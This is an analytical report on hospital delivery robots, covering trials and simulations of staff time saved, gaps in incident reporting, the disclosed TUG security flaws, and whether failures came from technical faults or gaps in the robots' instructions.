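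Measuring staff time directly would be better than counting tasks. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* cites a seven-month trial that found another delivery robot had no direct effect on how far nurses walked.

Even if the saved steps were counted correctly, people would still disagree about what they were worth. Koppel points out that a nurse walking down a hallway may see a patient struggling, hear someone gasp or notice a dangerous reading on a monitor, none of which Moxi does. Tietze and McBride argue that a robot improves safety by keeping nurses on the ward, where they can watch their patients. Who is right probably depends on the errand. A nurse who goes to the basement for supplies can't watch anyone on the ward, but one who fetches linen from the far end of the corridor passes patients' rooms on the way.

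## Whether the robots saved staff time

Few researchers have measured staff time directly, but Warmbein and Sehn (2025) did so in the seven-month trial mentioned above, at the university hospital in Munich. Their robot, JEEVES, was originally a moving minibar for hotels and had four refrigerated drawers. Patients on a nuclear medicine ward used a phone app to ask for water, towels, cool packs or toothbrushes, and the robot brought them. The app sent all other requests to a nurse or service assistant.

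The ward was about as easy for a robot to work in as a hospital ward can be. Patients came for planned treatment and stayed isolated in their rooms for 48 hours, so there were few visitors and very few emergency transports. The robot worked in only one of the ward's two corridors because fire doors separated them. Until the last month, the maker's operators supervised the robot whenever it ran.

The researchers began with a baseline, then added the app in the second month and the robot in the third. Every three to four weeks, they followed one nurse at a time through six shifts and classed each walk as short (under 10 metres), medium, or long (30 metres or more). They recorded 3,444 walks, two thirds of them short. Staff filled in 172 questionnaires, rating their stress and interruptions on a 20-point scale.

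Neither the app nor the robot had a direct effect on walking distance or stress. Long walks became less common towards the end, but the mix of short and long walks never differed significantly from the baseline. Median stress was 3 before the trial, 5.5 in the last round of observations with operators present, and 2.5 once the robot ran without them. The nurses' radiation doses didn't change either.

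A likely reason is that the robot had very little to do. In its six months there, patients made 657 requests through the app, three quarters of them for service items. That is roughly three a day, whereas the observed nurse made around 60 walks in one shift. With two or three nurses on each shift, the robot could hardly have changed the total even if it had handled every request. The trial is therefore weak evidence against delivery robots in general. It mainly shows that fetching water and towels was too small a part of these nurses' walking for a robot to make much difference.

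The trial had no comparison ward, which makes its stress ratings easy to misread. Median stress was 5 on shifts with service assistants and 2 on shifts without them, but the extra help may not have caused the difference, because the assistants worked on weekdays, when patients arrived, left and started new treatments. Someone also had to explain the technology to patients and set up the app for them, as Warmbein and Sehn point out, and a count of walks would miss this support work.

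### Faster deliveries in Maryland and China

Pharmacy staff at the University of Maryland Medical Center saved time. *Use of pharmacy delivery robots in intensive care units* (Summerfield, Seagull and colleagues, 2011) evaluated robots that carried medicines from three small pharmacies to the wards, in a programme that began as a pilot in 2003. According to the review *Use of Robots in Critical Care*, the robots were TUGs and didn't carry controlled drugs or medicines that patients needed immediately. The review reports that the average time from receiving an order to sending it out fell by 29.6%. Technicians spent 7.2 fewer hours on deliveries, and the hospital saved an estimated $14,100 a year. It is unclear whether the 7.2 hours were per day, which would be most of someone's job, or per week, which would be less than a fifth of it.

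Much of the improvement came before the robot set off on a delivery. Technicians produced labels and prepared orders faster, and finished medicines spent less time waiting to leave. A robot can't print labels, so the technicians presumably got more done because they weren't out delivering. Nurses became more satisfied with the pharmacy and considered its deliveries more reliable, but they didn't rate its orders as any more timely. Only 23 of the 149 surveys came from before the robots arrived, so the baseline is small.

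The extra tasks nurses complained about were sorting and storing the medicines, which technicians had previously done. The 7.2-hour figure covers only technicians' time and does not subtract the nurses' added work. Summerfield and colleagues found that the robots' reliability was a major issue for technicians but not for pharmacists, who dealt with the robots less.

The most favourable recent result comes from a 2026 paper in *Scientific Reports*, in which Li, Liu and Gao compared ten robots with 19 delivery workers at one hospital in China over six months. The robots delivered drugs and specimens 32% to 36% faster and with fewer omissions, and nurses and patients were more satisfied. The researchers estimate that the robots would save 6.9 million yuan (about a million US dollars) over ten years.

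Li and colleagues also report that the robots completed 7.3 times more trips than the workers, or about 14 times as many trips per robot as per worker. A robot that takes a third less time per trip can make one and a half times as many trips in an hour. Running around the clock instead of 40 hours a week would multiply this by about four, for a total of roughly six times as many trips. The rest of the difference presumably reflects smaller loads, or workers who had other duties or served several wards in one round, so the robots didn't necessarily do 7.3 times more work. These figures also don't measure how long nurses spent unloading the robots.

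What the robots replace also matters. Kirschling, Rough and Ludwig (2009) found that hourly manual deliveries of medicines at a 471-bed hospital spent an average of 32.6 minutes in transit. A robot that leaves as soon as a drug is ready could easily be faster than an hourly round, but it would have more trouble being faster than a person who carries the drug straight to the ward.

Another Chinese hospital had a much worse experience. According to *Application of information-intelligence technologies in pharmacy intravenous admixture services*, its two robots could carry only a few infusions at a time and were far slower and less flexible than people, because the building had no separate route for them. The pharmacy still relied mainly on people to deliver infusions to the wards on time.

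These results don't show whether robots save staff time in general. Georgadarellis and colleagues note that reviewers have covered 558 studies of robots in nursing, but that few rigorous studies examine real use. *Collaborative Robotics, Mobile Platforms, and Total Laboratory Automation in Clinical Diagnostics*, a 2026 review, advises laboratories to be cautious about reported gains because the evidence often comes from pilots or manufacturers' own case studies. One pilot it describes, at the Mayo Clinic, was a clear success, with a robot carrying specimens between two work areas and completing every trip without an escort.

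### Support work in a simulated hospital

A simulation can easily record every minute of support work, which is hard to do on a real ward. In two papers published in 2026, Siwek and Świetlicka, from two Polish universities, based their simulations on 33,079 transport requests from the University Medical Center Freiburg in Germany. The records cover 92 days and give the time, starting point and destination of each request.

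In the simulations, either a porter or a robot carries each item. A porter walks to the item, picks it up and delivers it. With a robot, someone has to walk over to load it, and someone has to meet it at the destination to unload it. The robot also needs cleaning after carrying samples or surgical instruments. It moves at three quarters of a porter's speed, and on 2% of trips it develops a fault that takes an average of 12 minutes to fix.

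In the main experiment of the earlier paper, two robots made the service slightly worse. The share of requests that were late or unfinished rose from 6.6% to 7.0%, and among urgent requests from 3.8% to 4.6%. Support work took 56.4 minutes per day per 100 beds. The porters' idle time in stretches of at least ten minutes fell by 11.5 minutes per day per 100 beds, a tiny part of the 2,068 minutes they had without robots, but the hope was that it would rise. With four robots, support work grew to about 100 minutes and the share of late or unfinished requests to 7.4%.

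Siwek and Świetlicka counted idle time only in stretches that met a ten-minute threshold, because scattered minutes are hard to use. If a porter has 20 idle minutes and has to help a robot for two minutes in the middle, the remaining 18 minutes are split into two stretches of nine, and neither counts. The threshold is the researchers' own choice, but a robot that saves one long walk and needs help twice can easily leave a porter with less usable time, even if it reduces the porter's total working time.

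### An objective that leaves out interruptions

The later paper, *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, concerns the software that decides whether a porter or a robot takes each request. Whenever a request comes in, the main rule predicts what would happen if a porter took it and if each idle robot took it, including the support work. It then picks the option with the fewest predicted minutes late, counting each minute four times for urgent requests. The researchers use the same measure to judge the results. For *n* requests, the average weighted lateness is

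*J* = (1/*n*) × Σ *w* × max(0, *T* − *D*),

where *w* is a request's weight, *T* is the time of delivery and *D* is the deadline. Anything that arrives on time adds nothing. A blood sample that is three minutes late adds 12 to the sum, and a bag of supplies that is three minutes late adds three.

Suppose a robot needs someone to load a blood sample that is due at 10:25. The nearest porter is helping an unsteady patient back to bed. If she breaks off to load the robot, the sample arrives at 10:24 and adds nothing to the sum. An idle porter could do it, but he is two minutes further away, so the sample would arrive at 10:26 and add four. Interrupting the first porter therefore gets the better score. The score would be the same if she were drinking coffee, because helping a patient isn't a transport request and has no deadline in the formula.

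The simulated porters always finish what they are doing before they answer a robot, so they never abandon a patient. But robots still call them while they are busy. In the scenarios where robots depended on porters for at least part of their support, 46% of robot missions began when no porter was idle, compared with 18% when the researchers sent out about as many robots at random.

The difference arises because sending a robot seems most useful when many requests are waiting, which is also when everyone who could load it is busy. Under this rule, a robot waited an average of 6.3 minutes for each person it called, compared with 4.9 minutes when the choice was random. The rule took the support work into account, but the researchers also tested a version that ignored it, with the same number of robot trips. Where porters did all the support, that version used almost all of its trips for blood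 samples at busy times, and 96% of the robot deliveries were late.

A one-sentence rule did better. It follows the main rule but sends a robot only if idle staff can load and unload it, and otherwise leaves the job to a porter. This nearly halved the calls to staff and reduced lateness by 8%.

| How the software assigned requests | Robot trips per day | Calls to staff per day | Staff minutes saved per day | Average weighted lateness (minutes) |
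|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porters only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Main rule, minimising predicted lateness | 2.6 | 6.5 | 11.9 | 1.08 |
| Main rule, but only with idle staff at both ends | 1.4 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 0.99 |
| Robots at random, about as often as the main rule | 2.7 | 6.7 | 14.2 | 1.12 |
| A robot whenever staff are idle and the deadline allows | 40.8 | 100.0 | 204.7 | 1.80 |

Most of the improvement came from sending fewer robots, and porters alone still had the lowest average lateness. The porters' advantage came from scenarios in which staff were unavailable 80% of the time. When staff were easier to find, the main rule did about as well as porters alone, but it gave robots so few requests that a hospital could hardly justify buying them.

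The last row of the table is the closest match to a hospital that uses its robots heavily. Two robots made about 41 trips a day and saved 3.4 hours of staff time, but lateness nearly doubled. Robots can therefore save staff time in this simulation if the hospital accepts later deliveries. That may be worthwhile for linen but probably isn't for urgent blood samples.

Even the saved minutes didn't always help the porters. When the porters did all the support work, the main rule saved 4.7 staff minutes a day, but deliveries and support work together cut into their other duties as much as deliveries alone had before. The version that ignored support work saved 30.9 minutes a day but took 11.2 more minutes a day from those other duties. The robots' calls tended to come when the porters had something else to do, and time saved at another hour didn't make up for that.

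A staff shortage made the robots less useful, although shortages are a common reason for buying them. When the researchers cut the number of porters from 62 to 44, the main rule fell more than twice as far behind porters working alone, because the robots needed help from the same smaller group. Giving the robot somewhere to leave its load without anyone present halved the gap and saved more staff time.

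### Recorded requests and assumed deadlines

The Freiburg records don't include what each delivery contained, how urgent it was, how many staff were on duty or when the item arrived. Siwek and Świetlicka had to fill in all of this themselves.

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Time, origin and destination of requests | Recorded in Freiburg |
| Paths through the buildings | Recorded in Freiburg |
| Contents and urgency | Assumed; 40% urgent samples in the later paper |
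| Deadlines | Assumed; from 25 minutes for samples to two hours for supplies |
| Staffing and other duties | Assumed |
| Loading, unloading and cleaning times | Assumed |
| Elevator capacity | Assumed |

Some of these assumptions affect the results far more than the robots do. In another experiment from the earlier paper, porters without robots delivered 55% of requests late when the hospital had two elevators, but only 3% when it had four. Adding robots changed the share of late deliveries by at most about 1.4 percentage points in any of these scenarios. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility of autonomous medication delivery robots considering elevator utilization*, also found that a medicine robot's performance depended on how crowded the elevators were. They recommend sending the robot when the elevators are quieter, partly for the staff's benefit.

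The simulations therefore can't show how many minutes a real hospital would gain or lose. The later paper's 15,180 runs reduce random error but don't correct a wrong deadline, so adding more runs wouldn't help. The simulated staff are also mainly porters, so the results provide little evidence about nurses' time.

A simulation can show how a particular way of assigning work leads to a particular kind of trouble. The finding about busy porters is more believable than the exact percentages because it rests on two plausible conditions, that robots need help from the people they are meant to relieve and that the software calls on robots most when those people are busy. The finding also held when the researchers halved the share of urgent samples. Then, 48% of the main rule's missions began with no idle porter, compared with 20% at random. The problem could be worse on real wards, where an emergency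 can occupy several people at once, or milder, because people can tell a robot to wait.

### What to count instead

Siwek and Świetlicka recommend that hospitals record every physical delivery, including its contents, urgency, request and arrival times, and each time a person had to deal with the robot. These records would replace most of Siwek and Świetlicka's assumptions with data. They would also show how much support work each delivery needs, which a total like Diligent's 1.3 million tasks doesn't show.

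The minutes should then be added up separately for each occupation. Suppose a robot saves pharmacy technicians a total of an hour a day but adds three minutes of work for each of 12 nurses. The hospital saves 24 minutes a day overall, but the nurses lose 36. If the hospital bought the robot to relieve its nurses, the robot has failed at that purpose despite the overall saving.

Interruptions need to be counted separately, because two minutes of loading can do far more harm than the loss of two minutes if it makes a nurse lose track of a dose. The lateness formula could include a penalty for every call that reaches a busy person. Nobody knows how large the penalty should be, and it would have to differ between an oncology ward and a post-natal one, but zero is almost certainly too low. The rule that sends robots only when idle staff are available in effect sets a very high penalty, and it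 also reduced lateness.

A good measure would also include the time nurses spend walking when they no longer trust the robot with a job, as at Good Samaritan. A hospital can measure this only if it follows the staff as well as the robot, as the researchers did in Munich, and starts before the robot arrives.

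## What incident records contain and what they miss

Public records contain very little about hospital delivery robots, although governments already collect reports about dangerous products and injuries at work. Those reports should make accidents easier to count than minutes of staff time, but in the United States, a delivery robot's maker probably doesn't have to tell the medical device regulator when the robot knocks somebody over. The best documented case is a set of security flaws that, as far as anyone knows, never hurt anybody.

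### Is a delivery robot a medical device?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices and publishes reports of their failures in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries. FDA slides list reporting among the general controls, which apply to every class of device, including the least risky.

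*Regulating Healthcare Robots*, a law review article by Simshaw, Terry and colleagues (2016), quotes the legal definition of a medical device, which covers any product its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body. A robot that carries lunch trays does none of this. A robot that carries antibiotics comes closer, but it only transports the drug that treats the patient.

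Simshaw and colleagues gave UCSF's delivery robots as an example of "routine task" robots, and thought it unclear how the FDA would treat such robots if they gradually took on healthcare tasks. They looked for clues in the FDA's guidance on phone apps, which limited its oversight to apps that both are medical devices and could endanger a patient by malfunctioning. A robot that loses an urgent blood sample can endanger a patient, but that danger alone doesn't make a robot meant for transport a medical device.

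The definition of a medical device draws the line in some odd places. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 880—General Hospital and Personal Use Devices* includes the infusion stand, the pole that holds a bag of fluid beside a bed. An FDA order (2020) puts powered wheeled stretchers in class II, the middle risk class. Robots that disinfect empty rooms with ultraviolet light are also in class II, according to the trade magazine 24x7. The maker of an infusion stand therefore has to report a serious accident, but the maker of a 300-pound robot that delivers the bag apparently doesn't. This conclusion is based on the wording of the definition, not on an FDA ruling about delivery robots, and it could change with a robot's tasks. For example, a robot that moves empty beds might count as something like a powered stretcher if a hospital wanted it to move patients too.

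An ordinary web search finds no report about a hospital delivery robot in MAUDE, the FDA's database of medical device reports. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the database has its own search form, but a report would be surprising anyway. Anyone can send the FDA a voluntary report, but a nurse would first have to think of the robot as a medical device. Even if the FDA classified delivery robots as medical devices, their makers would have to report serious injuries such as a broken hip, but not problems such as a blocked corridor.

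### Records of injuries, lawsuits and news stories

Workplace safety rules apply whether or not the robot is a medical device. US employers must report deaths, amputations and hospital admissions to the authorities, and most must keep a log of injuries that need more than first aid. A hospital's log should include a porter who breaks a wrist falling over a robot, but a nurse who gets a bruise probably won't appear in it. The log covers only workers, so it leaves out patients and visitors. Court records cover anyone who sues, but few people sue over a bruise, and those with worse injuries may settle before filing anything. Both sources could contain cases involving delivery robots, but they couldn't show how often the robots hit people.

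Two public databases collect incidents involving AI, mostly from news coverage. The monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, seems to have just one entry on hospital delivery robots, *Critical Vulnerabilities in Hospital Robots Expose Patient Safety and Privacy Risks*, which concerns the security flaws in Aethon's TUG. The software that writes the monitor's summaries classed the flaws as a hazard, meaning a plausible future harm, because nobody had reported any actual harm.

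Incident databases contain more records about delivery robots on streets and campuses than about those in hospitals. OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Property Damage in Chicago* (2026) describes two crashes in which robots from the companies Serve and Coco shattered the glass of bus shelters. OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles* (2026) lists injuries, property damage and blocked sidewalks. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 813*, a Starship Technologies robot reportedly reversed into an Arizona State University employee in September 2023, knocked her down, and moved towards her again while she was on the ground.

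This doesn't show that street robots are more dangerous than hospital ones. Videos of the Chicago crashes went viral, and bystanders are much less likely to film in a hospital corridor, where patients have a right to privacy. The Arizona case became public a year later through a police report, described in 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize*. A nurse hit by a robot would probably tell a manager, not the police. Several of the Washington nurses who talked to Proof News insisted on anonymity.

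Serve Robotics, which now owns Moxi's maker, wrote in its March 2026 *Form 10-K*, an annual report to investors, that it had "not experienced material safety incidents" to date. The statement deserves some weight because investors can sue a listed company that misleads them. But "material" means roughly that an investor would care, so an incident in which a robot trapped a worker in an elevator without injuring her would hardly qualify. Serve adds that its partners require timely reports of any material incident. Such contracts may give a hospital the information it needs, but the public doesn't see the reports.

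### Collisions and blockages that people described

Most of what is publicly known about physical incidents in hospitals comes from people who weren't filling in any official form.

| What happened | How it became public |
|---|---|
| A robot turned around in an elevator at Stanford and nearly knocked a medical student down | The student wrote to a website |
| TUGs ran into computers and glass doors at UCSF | A nurse told a reporter |
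| A TUG ran into staff, patients and visitors on crowded medical wards | Staff told ethnographers |
| A robot made a nurse and her patient leave an elevator in Trondheim | The nurse told researchers who were studying the building |
| A robot blocked a basement corridor in Sønderborg and held up two workers for about five minutes | Researchers were following the robot |
| A robot repeatedly knocked over a mail carrier's scooter in Odense | The mail carrier told a researcher |
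| Moxi wedged a worker into the corner of an elevator in Tacoma | A colleague told reporters anonymously |

None of these accounts describes a serious injury or a medicine that disappeared for good. The nurses at Good Samaritan worried about losing blood samples, but it is unclear how often that happened.

This is a short list for robots that make hundreds of thousands of trips a year, and they may well be fairly safe. They move slowly and stop for obstacles, and if one had badly hurt a patient, a lawsuit or a news story would probably have followed. The same reasoning doesn't work for minor collisions. If *N* collisions happen and each has a chance *r* of reaching a public record, the chance that none of them does is

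(1 − *r*)^*N*.

Suppose half of all serious injuries become public. If five occurred, there would be only a 3% chance that none would be public. But if just one minor collision in 100 becomes public, there would be a 37% chance that none would be public after 100 collisions. It would take about 300 collisions to reduce that chance to 5%. Both rates are invented, but the true rate for minor collisions is probably closer to one in 100 than to a half.

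An accident rate also requires a count of trips or miles, which robot fleets record automatically. UCSF Health's robots travelled over 19,738 miles in 2022–23, according to Aethon. If staff there had counted one collision a month, the rate would have been about one every 1,600 miles. The industry-wide total is much less certain. A co-founder of the security company Cynerio estimated that most hospitals with TUGs had two to three dozen, but Sinai Hospital in Baltimore started with four and the hospital in Aabenraa had eight.

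### Five security flaws in the TUG

Cynerio, which sells cybersecurity to hospitals, found the flaws in December 2021 while working for a hospital it has not named, according to CyberScoop's *Hospital hallway robots get patches for potentially serious bugs*. Cynerio's *JekyllBot 5 Vulnerability Report* (2022) explains that a researcher noticed odd network traffic that seemed to involve the elevator and door sensors. The traffic led to the server that controls the hospital's TUGs, where the researcher could see the robots' status, maps of the building, and pictures and video from their cameras.

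The server didn't properly check who was sending it commands. An intruder could have driven the robots into people, cancelled their deliveries, opened their medicine drawers or tied up elevators. The robots at this hospital weren't connected to the internet, but Cynerio found several other hospitals whose robots were, and could control those from its own laboratory.

Cynerio warned the hospitals and reported the flaws to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In CISA's coordinated disclosure process, the finder and the manufacturer work on a fix before the public hears about the problem. The details came out on April 12, 2022, about four months after the discovery. CISA's *Aethon TUG Home Base Server* rates the severity of the worst flaw at 9.8 out of 10 and the other four between 7.6 and 8.2. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) sent hospitals an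 alert, *ICS Advisory* (2022), the next day.

By then Aethon had Version 24 of the server software, which fixed all five flaws. It went through every site to install the update and check that firewalls were on. At some hospitals, the robots also needed new firmware and an updated operating system.

Cynerio and Aethon both said they had no evidence that attackers had used the flaws, and CISA knew of no public tools for exploiting them. *TUG Home Base Server*, an entry in a vulnerability catalogue, lists only these five flaws and no public attack code. An attacker who steered robots into people would have been hard to overlook, but someone could still have got in unnoticed, since an intruder who only looked through a camera might have left no trace.

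Cynerio and Aethon disagreed about whether the flaws put patients' privacy at risk. Cynerio listed access to medical records among the risks, and The HIPAA Journal's *JekyllBot:5 Vulnerabilities Allow Hackers to Take Control of Aethon TUG Hospital Robots* repeats the concern. Aethon told CyberScoop that its system "does not interact with any sensitive data". Cynerio had a commercial interest in making the flaws sound alarming, and Aethon had one in playing them down. CISA mentions a risk to "sensitive information" without naming medical records. Even if Aethon was right about the records, its statement doesn't address the cameras, and a picture of a patient in a hospital gown is also sensitive.

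This was a plain technical fault. The system had user accounts, administrator rights and locks on the medicine drawers, so its designers had clearly intended to control who could do what, but the software failed to enforce those rules. It was clear without interviewing nurses that a stranger shouldn't be able to open a medicine drawer.

### Complaints with nowhere to go

The TUG security flaws were well suited to the system that handled them. Cynerio had a business reason to look for problems and knew where to report them, and Aethon was clearly responsible for the software. The same update worked for every hospital because no hospital wants outsiders controlling its robots. An update that made the robots' announcements quieter would be harder to distribute this way, since it might please an oncology ward but cause missed deliveries on another ward.

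The mail carrier in Odense had a much smaller problem, but it was much harder to report. She wasn't injured, so an American-style workplace injury log wouldn't have included it. No intruder was involved, so there was no security flaw. She complained to the ward, but the ward didn't manage the robot.

A form for reporting malfunctions wouldn't have helped the nurse in Trondheim either, because the elevator override worked as its programmers intended and she would have had no malfunction to report. In Denmark, the porters who switched robots off had an obvious reason not to report it, and kitchen staff often couldn't tell sabotage from a breakdown, so even a careful record of stopped robots would have mixed the two.

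Fieldworkers found these problems because they followed people and robots and let staff raise whatever bothered them. They are much less likely to see a rare accident. If a robot seriously injures someone once in 100,000 trips, a researcher who watches 200 trips has about a 0.2% chance of seeing it happen. An official record would be far more likely to include such an injury, provided someone has a duty to report it.

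## Which failures were technical faults and which were specification gaps

Incident databases can't show why delivery robots fail, but fieldworkers and nurses have described many failures in enough detail to sort them roughly. The table covers the six deployments with the fullest accounts: the American hospital where Mutlu and Forlizzi studied the TUG, St. Olavs in Trondheim, the three Danish hospitals, and MultiCare in Washington State. A failure counts as a specification gap if it would have happened even with the robot following its instructions exactly. The robots' code and settings aren't public, so the instructions in the second column are mostly inferred from how the robots behaved.

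| Deployment | Instruction to the robot | What happened | What was missing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TUG, medical wards | Announce every arrival | It interrupted a phone call | Whether anyone was free to listen | Gap |
| TUG, medical wards | Stop before hitting people | Staff felt it pushed past them | Who goes first | Gap |
| TUG, medical wards | Come for linen at fixed hours | Nobody was free to load it | A person with time to load | Gap |
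| TUG, medical wards | Avoid people and objects | It hit both in crowded corridors | Nothing in the instructions | Fault |
| Trondheim | Take over the elevator when needed | A nurse and her patient had to get out | An exception for occupied elevators | Gap |
| Sønderborg | Stop if anything is too close | Robots blocked a narrow corridor | What to do if the way stays blocked | Partly a gap |
| Sønderborg | Pull kitchen carts through the basement | Some porters switched robots off | A benefit for the porters | Refusal, partly provoked by a gap |
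| Aabenraa | Enter the kitchen one at a time | Staff reported queuing robots as broken | A sign that the robots were only waiting | Gap |
| Odense | Drive to the ward | A cleaner had to find someone to unload | Who should meet the robot | Gap |
| Odense | Avoid obstacles | A robot knocked over a scooter | Nothing in the instructions | Fault |
| MultiCare | Travel between floors | Moxi got lost and needed an escort | Nothing in the instructions | Fault |
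| MultiCare | Take blood samples to the laboratory | Nurses stopped sending them | A limit on how late a sample could be | Refusal, caused by a fault |
| MultiCare | Ride the elevator | Moxi wedged a worker into a corner | Perhaps a rule to wait for an empty car | Unclear |

Six of the 13 rows describe specification gaps, one describes a partial gap, and three describe technical faults. These totals don't show which kind of failure is more common, because one row can cover a single elevator ride and another months of trouble. Moxi's navigation errors probably spoiled far more trips than the scooter did.

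### Failures that are hard to sort

The Sønderborg robots made the corridor unusable even though they stopped as instructed. The safety stop is still necessary, even if it looks like a specification gap, because an emergency patient may suddenly come out of a hospital elevator, as Aalborg University notes in its account of Tornbjerg Eriksen's research.

Some simple arithmetic helps to separate what an instruction could have fixed from what it couldn't. Suppose a trip takes *T* minutes of driving, someone comes too close *r* times per minute of driving, and each stop lasts *s* minutes. The whole trip then takes about

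*T* × (1 + *rs*) minutes.

If someone comes too close to the robot every two minutes of travel, 30-second stops stretch a ten-minute trip to 12.5 minutes. The two workers in Sønderborg had to wait about five minutes, and stops of that length would stretch the trip to 35 minutes. An instruction to back up or call for help would shorten the stops, but the hospital would need a wider corridor or quieter hours to reduce their number. The length of the stops was a specification gap, but their number came mostly from using this robot in this building.

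The blood samples at Good Samaritan are hard to classify for another reason. A fault led nurses to stop sending samples by robot, and they could easily have kept refusing after a repair because they wouldn't have noticed it. An instruction to alert the sender whenever a sample fell five minutes behind schedule might have limited the damage by letting nurses retrieve the sample before it became useless.

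The scooter problem in Odense was a technical fault, but Hansen fixed it with a new instruction, changing the robot's zones rather than its sensors. Better sensors can't fill gaps in a robot's instructions, but this case shows that a rule can sometimes make up for a poor sensor.

Staff descriptions do not reliably show whether a failure was a technical fault or a specification gap. Rasmussen and colleagues quote a worker from the Sønderborg study whose complaint sounds like a technical fault: "Errors occur, and the robots do not as they are told". But some of the robots were stopping as their developers intended, and porters had switched others off.

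### What the instructions left out

Poor timing caused both the TUG's interruptions and its missed loads of linen. The robot had a schedule and a rule for arrivals, but neither took account of what the staff were doing at that moment.

In Trondheim, the override wrongly gave a nurse with a patient the same priority as anyone else who might be using the elevator. The TUG's rule for corridors didn't cover priority at all. Hospitals can write down at least some of these distinctions. According to Oslo University Hospital's staff guide (2023), a robot first asks a person in its way to move, but drives around a box or another robot. By contrast, Norwegian SciTech News reports that the Trondheim robots told trolleys and even walls to get out of the way. Staff in the Oslo hospital's goods reception area can also give urgent shipments priority.

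Other gaps concerned burdens on people outside the task. The robots' tasks did not account for the time of the porters in Sønderborg or the mail carrier in Odense, who did not send or receive anything by robot. The simulated dispatch rule that called busy porters away had the same gap, because its formula counted late deliveries but not interrupted work. A robot can complete every delivery under such instructions while people around it lose more time than its users gain.

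The instructions also did not specify what counts as delivered. In Odense, Hubot reached the right ward, but nobody was there to take the samples until a cleaner went looking. In Texas, Moxi left clean sheets in the right rooms, but the unused ones became an expense. A blood sample should count as delivered when the laboratory has it and can still use it, while for linen it may be enough that the cart is near the cupboard.

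Finally, many robots had no good way to get help when they were stuck. In Sønderborg, nobody in particular was responsible for rescuing them. *Navigating future hospital logistics*, by Apa, Aino and colleagues, reports that people in a Finnish hospital pilot wanted a robot to tell them when something was wrong and when it had priority in a corridor. Such messages would also have helped in Aabenraa, where staff kept calling a technician about robots that were only waiting their turn.

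Most of these gaps involved a decision that somebody at the hospital had to make first, as with the porters and kitchen staff in Sønderborg, rather than simply a detail that a programmer forgot. Where nobody made that decision, the robot's default settings determined what happened.

### What the successful deployments share

The six deployments failed in different ways. The Trondheim deployment had one bad rule, and a better one already existed. On the American wards, the same rules suited some staff but not others. In Sønderborg, two groups of workers wanted to use the same narrow corridor. At MultiCare, the robot often couldn't find its way.

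The successes have more in common than the failures do, because most came from arranging the work so that the robot needed fewer instructions. Karolinska gave its robots their own elevators, so nobody had to decide when a patient should have priority over a trolley. Odense had a short, regular route and wide corridors. According to VentureBeat's *What Moxi the robot is learning from nurses in Texas*, the 10 or 12 things every new patient needs came packed in preset boxes during Moxi's Texas trial, so the robot didn't have to collect each item separately.

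Someone also had time to help. The post-natal ward had a maintenance worker who was always around to load linen, Odense had Hansen, and nurses at Sinai Hospital could call the pharmacy. Tornbjerg Eriksen likewise concludes that hospitals need dedicated support staff and a clear division of responsibility for the robots. An obvious benefit probably helped too. Some of Karolinska's trolleys weigh up to 500 kilos, according to Coor, and few people would want to push one by hand.

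Coor runs the robots at Karolinska, so it has reason to present them favourably. None of these hospitals tested which arrangements mattered. A task that needs few instructions may also be too small to save much time, like fetching water and towels in Munich.

### When the robot can't do the job

Many complaints, especially those about Moxi, describe a robot that wasn't good enough. A robot that can't work out which elevator to take needs better navigation, no matter how well someone has specified how it should behave around people. Laurel Riek, who studies human-robot interaction at the University of California, San Diego, told Proof News that workers end up babysitting robots, for instance by charging their batteries or freeing them when they get stuck.

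Even MultiCare's favourable figures are consistent with this explanation. The 9,955 deliveries that its executives advertised were all made at Deaconess Hospital in Spokane, according to The Suburban Times' *MultiCare welcomes Moxi the robot at Puget Sound area hospitals* (2023). Four robots spent 6,162 hours on them, or about 37 minutes per delivery, and each delivery replaced what MultiCare's step count suggests was a five-minute walk. The robots may have spent some of that time waiting for a load, but the wait would also matter to a nurse who needs something soon.

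The nurses' complaints came from Puyallup and Tacoma, while the best numbers came from Spokane, so both could be accurate.

If Moxi had navigated perfectly, it would not have needed escorts, and nurses would probably have trusted it with samples. But the hospitals would still have had pneumatic tubes for many of the same errands, and the nurses would still have wanted colleagues to cover their breaks. Those objections concern whether to have the robot at all, and no instruction to Moxi would have answered them. Specification gaps therefore explain rather little of what went wrong at MultiCare.

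The robot's technical limits explain much less of what happened in Trondheim, where the nurse and her patient ended up in the basement because the robot successfully took over the elevator. They also can't fully explain why the TUG's announcements annoyed one group of nurses and pleased another.

### Whether researchers found what they were looking for

Ethnographers study how people work together, so they may notice social problems sooner than technical ones. Tornbjerg and Kanstrup sorted their material into 64 codes and then 12 themes. Errors and breakdowns were among the themes, but the paper focuses on how the robots adjusted to the basement, how staff worked around them, and sabotage. The evidence came from interviews, observation and guided tours, not from the robots' logs, so it couldn't show how often the machines malfunctioned.

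The Trondheim case is less open to this criticism because Fostervold's team was studying the building, and the nurse brought up the elevator herself. Mutlu and Forlizzi report breakdowns as well as social trouble, and they would have had little reason to include the breakdowns if they had wanted a purely social explanation.

Selective publication is a harder problem, because a robot that brings the linen every day for ten years is unlikely to become the subject of a paper. This mainly makes robots look worse than they are, but it could also distort the proportions of faults and gaps. Suppose half of all failures are faults and half are gaps, but researchers and reporters are three times as likely to write about a gap, since a robot that orders a patient out of an elevator is more interesting than one with a flat battery. Three quarters of the published failures would then be gaps. The table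 at the start of this section can't rule out such a bias.

The comparisons that include a success are more reliable. Mutlu and Forlizzi describe both wards that liked the TUG and wards that hated it, and Tornbjerg Eriksen studied Odense as well as Sønderborg, with robots from the same maker. In both comparisons, much of the difference lay in the surroundings, the task and the help available. But a skilled technical manager had also spent years improving the Odense robots, so the machines weren't quite equal.

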